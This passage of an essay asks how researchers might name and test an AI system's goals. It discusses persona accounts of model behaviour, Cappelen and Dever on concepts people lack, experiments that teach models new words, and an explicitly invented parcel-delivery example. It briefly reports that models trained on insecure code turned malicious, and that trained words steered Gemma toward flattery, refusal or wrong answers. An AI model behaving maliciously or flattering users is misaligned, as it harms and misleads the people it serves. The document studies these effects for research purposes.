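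Ngo counts the work on personas among the most original thinking about AI. In the comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, leogao calls this work "unfalsifiable just so stories" and doubts that it has produced anything of value. Another commenter guesses that it helped guide the research on insecure code, but is unsure.

The objection has some force, and Lavoisier made much the same complaint about phlogiston. Human writing contains characters of almost every sort, so whether a model is kind, cruel or erratic, someone can think of a character who would behave that way. Marks and colleagues can also explain behaviour that fits no character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly. They also show that people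 with quite different views of where a model's goals lie can each explain the coin-toss result.

Zhou and Ackerman's results are just as easy to reconcile with personas. A character who cared about saving lives would presumably try harder when a thousand were at stake, so the lack of an effect looks like evidence against personas. But a defender could say that the Assistant's character is that of a conscientious professional, who would write equally well whatever the prize.

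But some of the narrower claims could have failed. Models trained on insecure code might have become malicious even when the user in the training examples had asked for such code, but they didn't. Researchers who studied the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o also found an internal representation that was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse in other ways too, and weakening it made the model behave better. The researchers might have found no such connection, so the explanation wasn't just fitted to the facts afterward.

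These results would be stronger evidence if Marks and colleagues had predicted them, but most came before their account, and the insecure-code result was a surprise. Hertz's waves were better evidence for Maxwell's field because Maxwell's equations had predicted them years before. To make a comparable prediction, someone would have to say, before a model is trained on a new set of examples, which character those examples suggest and how the model will behave in unrelated situations. Marks and colleagues also suggest that their account might not work for a system trained to interpret industrial sensors or to run machinery in hundreds of factories. Human characters might offer such a system little to imitate, so it could develop goals that no persona explains.

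## How could a new term for an AI goal be introduced and tested?

If no familiar motive or character explained what an AI system was aiming at, researchers could easily coin a word for its goal, but giving the word a meaning would be harder. People use many words that they can't define. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he was still talking about elms when he said "elm", because other English speakers can tell the trees apart and he meant what they mean. For a new word for an AI system's goal, there might be no experts who could identify the goal.

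### Finding a near equivalent or learning the concept

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people have started to die younger. An AI system searches for the cause in sources such as medical records, weather data and traffic records. It identifies a single factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might cut across every category people have, including disease and weather.

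One response is to use a human concept that is close enough, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain rather than describing it, but a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" will rarely go wrong. A near equivalent works as long as the differences don't matter. If an agent's goal were close to "keeping its options open", people could use that phrase until they met a case where it didn't match the goal.

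The other response, integration, is to acquire the concept. Cappelen and Dever's example is an invented word, "gloobish". It could mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", or it could mean the feature itself, with the system's behaviour used only to identify it. The first meaning is easy to set up, but people learn very little from it. Someone who reads no Greek can declare that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and still not know what those words mean.

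The first kind of word can be a useful start, as Johannsen's "gene" was, but "the agent wants gloobish things" would then mean only that the agent wants whatever it picks out. Even the second kind isn't enough for predicting behaviour. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't have identified one in a wood. To predict what an AI system will do from a word for its goal, people would also have to learn to apply the word before seeing what the system did.

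Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can take over a meaning from an AI system in the way Putnam took over "elm". Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more, and an AI system may not know anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's outputs contain no meanings for people to borrow.

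Doctors can name a syndrome without supposing that the illness means anything by its symptoms. Similarly, if an AI system reliably brings about outcomes of one kind, people can name that kind whether or not the system means anything, though they would still have to work out which kind it is.

### Why radical translation may fail

Radical translation means working out an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, by matching what speakers say to their circumstances and assuming that they are mostly sensible. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made the idea famous, and a follower of theirs might say that it will always produce some translation of an AI system's outputs.

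Cappelen and Dever doubt this. People might recognise that a system is classifying things intelligently but find that none of their own categories divides things up the same way. Despite Davidson's objection, they would then have good evidence of a concept they had no translation for. Cappelen and Dever give more weight to the possibility that the method lacks the evidence it needs. A translator relies on the speaker's beliefs, desires and rational actions, and the AI systems they considered seemed to have no desires and only something loosely like beliefs.

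Cappelen and Dever have since taken a different view of language models, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If they are right, a translator can work with the model's beliefs and desires. But human categories still might not match the model's, and the book includes a chapter on contents that people lack.

People can still learn a concept when translation fails, as Kuhn said about phlogiston. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an unfamiliar category from examples of it.

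### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried learning from examples on a small scale in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, but their learner was a language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The method has six steps.

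1. Freeze the model, so that training cannot change any of its existing numbers.
2. Add one new token, and start it off with the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate".
3. Collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the intended trait and one that doesn't. After each question, add a request for an answer of the new kind, using the new token.
4. Adjust the new token's embedding, and nothing else, until the token makes the model favour answers with the trait.
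5. Ask the model what the new word means.
6. Put the model's description in the word's place and measure whether it has the same effect.

In the fourth step, training lowers a number called the loss. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write it out for their own version of the experiment. Let *c* be how much the logarithm of the probability of the answer with the trait has risen since training began, and *r* the same for the other answer. The loss is then

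−log σ(*β*(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(*βc*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)),

and *β* is a constant, which they set to 0.2. At the start *c* and *r* are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If *c* rises to 5 and *r* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. The first term rewards the model for preferring one answer to the other. The second stops it from doing this just by making both answers less likely, one more than the other.

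Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. In Mistral 7B, the model Park and colleagues used, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. The light form of ordinary retraining they compared this method with adjusts about 3.4 million.

### How well the words and descriptions worked

Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words on 700 questions and tested them on 100 others. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples:

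(score with the word − normal score)/(training score − normal score).

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for this word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a statement answer", its answers averaged 7.0 sentences, which closes 86% of the gap (35.9 of 41.7 sentences).

| Trait | New word | Model's description | First synonym |
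|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma's descriptions worked surprisingly well given that it had never seen a description of any of these words, but a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, helped produce them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the replies into a single instruction. Each question also asked for an answer of the new kind, so Gemini could often draw on examples of the trait as well as Gemma's statements about it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word "like".

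A description can also score very well while applying to different things from the word it is supposed to explain, as the 127% score for wrong answers suggests. The examples for this word were incorrect answers to the question, but the description included an instruction that the model should often answer with a single random word. "Lyon" and "spoon" are both wrong answers when someone asks for the capital of France, but they are different kinds of answer.

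### The "lack" answer

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained on single-sentence answers. Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, claiming it meant "not" or "without", and listed synonyms including "no", "lack" and "absence". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, the team at first thought "lack" was a failure.

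Hewitt and colleagues then tested "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma more or less just listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers. They call words like this machine-only synonyms, because the words affect models in ways people would not expect from their meaning.

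This result may not show that the two models share a concept that people lack. Not every odd word shortens the answers, since asking for "a record answer" left them at 42.8 sentences. But asking for "a text answer" brought them down to 17.7, nearly as far as "lack" did, and "text" has even less to do with brevity. The effect of "lack" may also have an ordinary explanation. A model might take "a lack answer" to be one that leaves things out, or associate "lack" with "laconic". Hewitt and colleagues reply that the two words share no word pieces, but models can learn about spelling in other ways.

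The finding is weak evidence of an unfamiliar concept. It is much better evidence that people shouldn't judge a model's description by how sensible it sounds, since Gemma's explanation of the word was nonsense but one of the synonyms it produced worked.

### A word for the model's idea of a good answer

In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word that comes closer to naming a value. They had a Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the highest-scoring answers, with the lowest-scoring ones as the contrast. So Gemma's own scores determined what the word meant, rather than a trait that people had picked.

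The researchers asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe, using the new word in place of "good" to describe the answer they wanted. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they put "extremely" before the word, but when they put "not" before it, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the new word seems to have combined correctly with "not", even though the training had never included that combination. Over 50 answers to each version, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "not".

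This is a small difference, partly because Gemma tends to give almost everything a 4. Showing that the word meant something other than "good" would require comparing it with the ordinary word on the same questions. A model can also give an answer a high score without trying to bring anything about. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings of outcomes made little or no difference to how well the models worked to achieve those outcomes.

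### Would ordinary words have done as well?

For each of the seven traits in the table, people chose the trait and wrote an English instruction to generate the examples, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." Each trait therefore had an adequate English description before the new word was introduced.

Park and colleagues compared new words with instructions of this kind. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. So the new words did little or nothing that English couldn't already do.

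Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, got a similar result with a word that a model learned from definitions instead of examples. The word stood for "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Without an instruction to avoid them, the model gave false answers to 28.7% of 1,000 questions. Telling it not to generate what the new word stood for reduced this to 21.9%, but using the plain word "hallucinations" in the instruction reduced it to 19.1%. Both reductions came mostly from the model declining to answer more often.

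Putting all the definitions in the prompt gave almost the same rate as the new word, 21.6%. Yet the two methods often gave different results on the same question. Their agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test of whether two descriptions mean the same thing should therefore compare their results case by case, not just on average.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word with a less obvious meaning, using answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this criterion without knowing what else such answers have in common. When the word was used to ask for such an answer, Gemma gave one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples in its prompt.

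Much of this may be brevity. When another new word was used to ask for a short answer, 72% of answers met the criterion, more than with the word trained for the purpose. However, adding the trained word to a request for lots of numbers raised the share of answers meeting the criterion from 10% to 24%, although only about 4% of them were short. The trained word seems to carry some information that "short" does not, but nobody has yet put that information into English.

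### From styles of answer to goals

Nearly all these words name styles. You can tell whether an answer is short or flattering by reading it, but you can identify a goal only by watching what a system brings about in different circumstances. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) uses new tokens to add skills to a model, but a skill isn't a goal either, since an agent can use the same skill for many purposes.

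Hewitt and colleagues' earlier paper suggests going further by training a word on pairs of behaviours whose difference people do not yet understand. For an agent, each pair could be an outcome it brought about and one it could have brought about but didn't, much as the AlphaZero study compared chosen and rejected lines of play. It is unknown whether a model could then describe the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody has worked out when such descriptions succeed, and that they may be less likely to succeed when a task depends less on particular words.

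People would also have to learn the word. After neologism learning, the model has a word that affects its behaviour, but a person who types it may know only that it produces the behaviour they see, as with the first kind of "gloobish". The model's description of the word helps if it is accurate. Otherwise, people have to study the examples themselves, as the grandmasters did.

### An invented example

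This example and its numbers are invented. An AI agent plans rounds for a parcel company's vans. The company wants cheap and punctual deliveries, but the agent often rejects plans that would be cheaper and more punctual than the one it chooses. Researchers show volunteers 300 pairs of plans, each containing one the agent chose and one it rejected. Eventually the volunteers can usually guess which plan the agent will choose, but they can't explain how. The researchers use the word "tolm" for whatever the volunteers have learned to recognize.

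They then compare "tolm" with two familiar descriptions of the goal, cutting costs and delivering on time. Raters give every plan a score from 0 to 10 on each description without knowing which plan the agent chose. If plan A scores *a* and plan B scores *b*, the description predicts that the agent will choose A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*s*(*a* − *b*))).

The number *s* measures how steadily the agent pursues the goal. The researchers use the original 300 pairs to estimate it separately for each description, so they don't have to assume that the agent is perfect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has a similar aim, and compares an agent's behaviour with what a candidate goal predicts at every level of competence.

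One test pair comes from a day of heavy snow. Plan A scores 7 for cheapness and plan B scores 4. With *s* = 0.4, the description "cut costs" gives A a probability of 77%. For tolm, A scores 3 and B scores 8, so with *s* = 0.5 the probability of A is only 8%. The agent chooses B. Each description's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the plan the agent chose, which is 2.1 bits for cutting costs and 0.11 bits for tolm. Giving each plan a probability of 50% would always result in a penalty of 1 bit.

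The researchers test 200 fresh pairs from ordinary weeks and 200 from new conditions, including snow, a strike and an unfamiliar city. The last row of the table is a longer paraphrase in ordinary English.

| Description | Right in ordinary weeks | Right in new conditions | Average penalty in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs | 148 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 1.05 bits |
| Deliver on time | 136 of 200 | 112 of 200 | 1.03 bits |
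| Both, in the best proportion | 158 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 1.07 bits |
| "Tolm" | 166 of 200 | 156 of 200 | 0.77 bits |
| Longer paraphrase | 162 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 0.83 bits |

In ordinary weeks, cost and punctuality together predict almost as well as tolm, so few people would bother with a new word. Under the new conditions, tolm predicts better. Predictions from the familiar descriptions even receive a slightly larger penalty than coin flips would, because they are as confident as before but wrong more often. Tolm and the best familiar combination disagree on 68 of the new pairs, and tolm is right on 50 of these. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

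In 40 of the new pairs, the plan with more tolm was more expensive and later, but the agent still chose it 30 times. So the agent was probably not choosing tolm to save money or time, though tolm could still be a means to something nobody has listed.

### Checking for luck and for a longer phrase

The volunteers learned "tolm" from the agent's own choices, which gave the word an advantage, but they might have overfitted by memorising chance patterns in those 300 pairs. They got 93% of the original pairs right, 83% of the fresh pairs from ordinary weeks and 78% of those in new conditions, so most of what they had learned carried over, though a little was accidental. A control group studied the same 300 pairs with the agent's choices replaced by coin tosses. Using their version of the word, they got 103 of the 200 new pairs right, about what they would get by guessing.

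The researchers must also choose their word before they see the test results. If they coined twenty useless words and tested them all, the best would score about 113 out of 200 by luck.

The researchers should also check that people mean the same thing by the word. Entropy had an equation to settle this, but tolm does not, so they teach the word to another group using 300 different pairs. The two groups agree about which plan has more tolm in 176 of the 200 new pairs. This agreement is good, but the researchers should check the 24 disagreements for a second meaning.

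Finally, somebody studies the original pairs and writes the longer paraphrase: the agent prefers plans in which any one van could break down and the others could still deliver its parcels that day, unless a driver would have to visit the same street twice. People who have never seen the examples score the plans using only this sentence, and get 150 right. Only one of the two groups is right on 26 of the plans, the tolm group on 16 and the paraphrase group on 10. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if the two descriptions were equally good.

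So "tolm" is probably just a short name for the agent's goal, which people could already think about using existing concepts. The company might still keep the word, as chess players keep "zugzwang", if people who had no part in inventing it found it useful.

If the newcomers had instead got only 125 right, that would be some evidence that the volunteers had learned a new concept, but the paraphrase might just have been poor. The case would be stronger if several people tried to write a paraphrase and each had to add another exception for every new batch of plans, while the volunteers kept predicting the agent's choices without further training.
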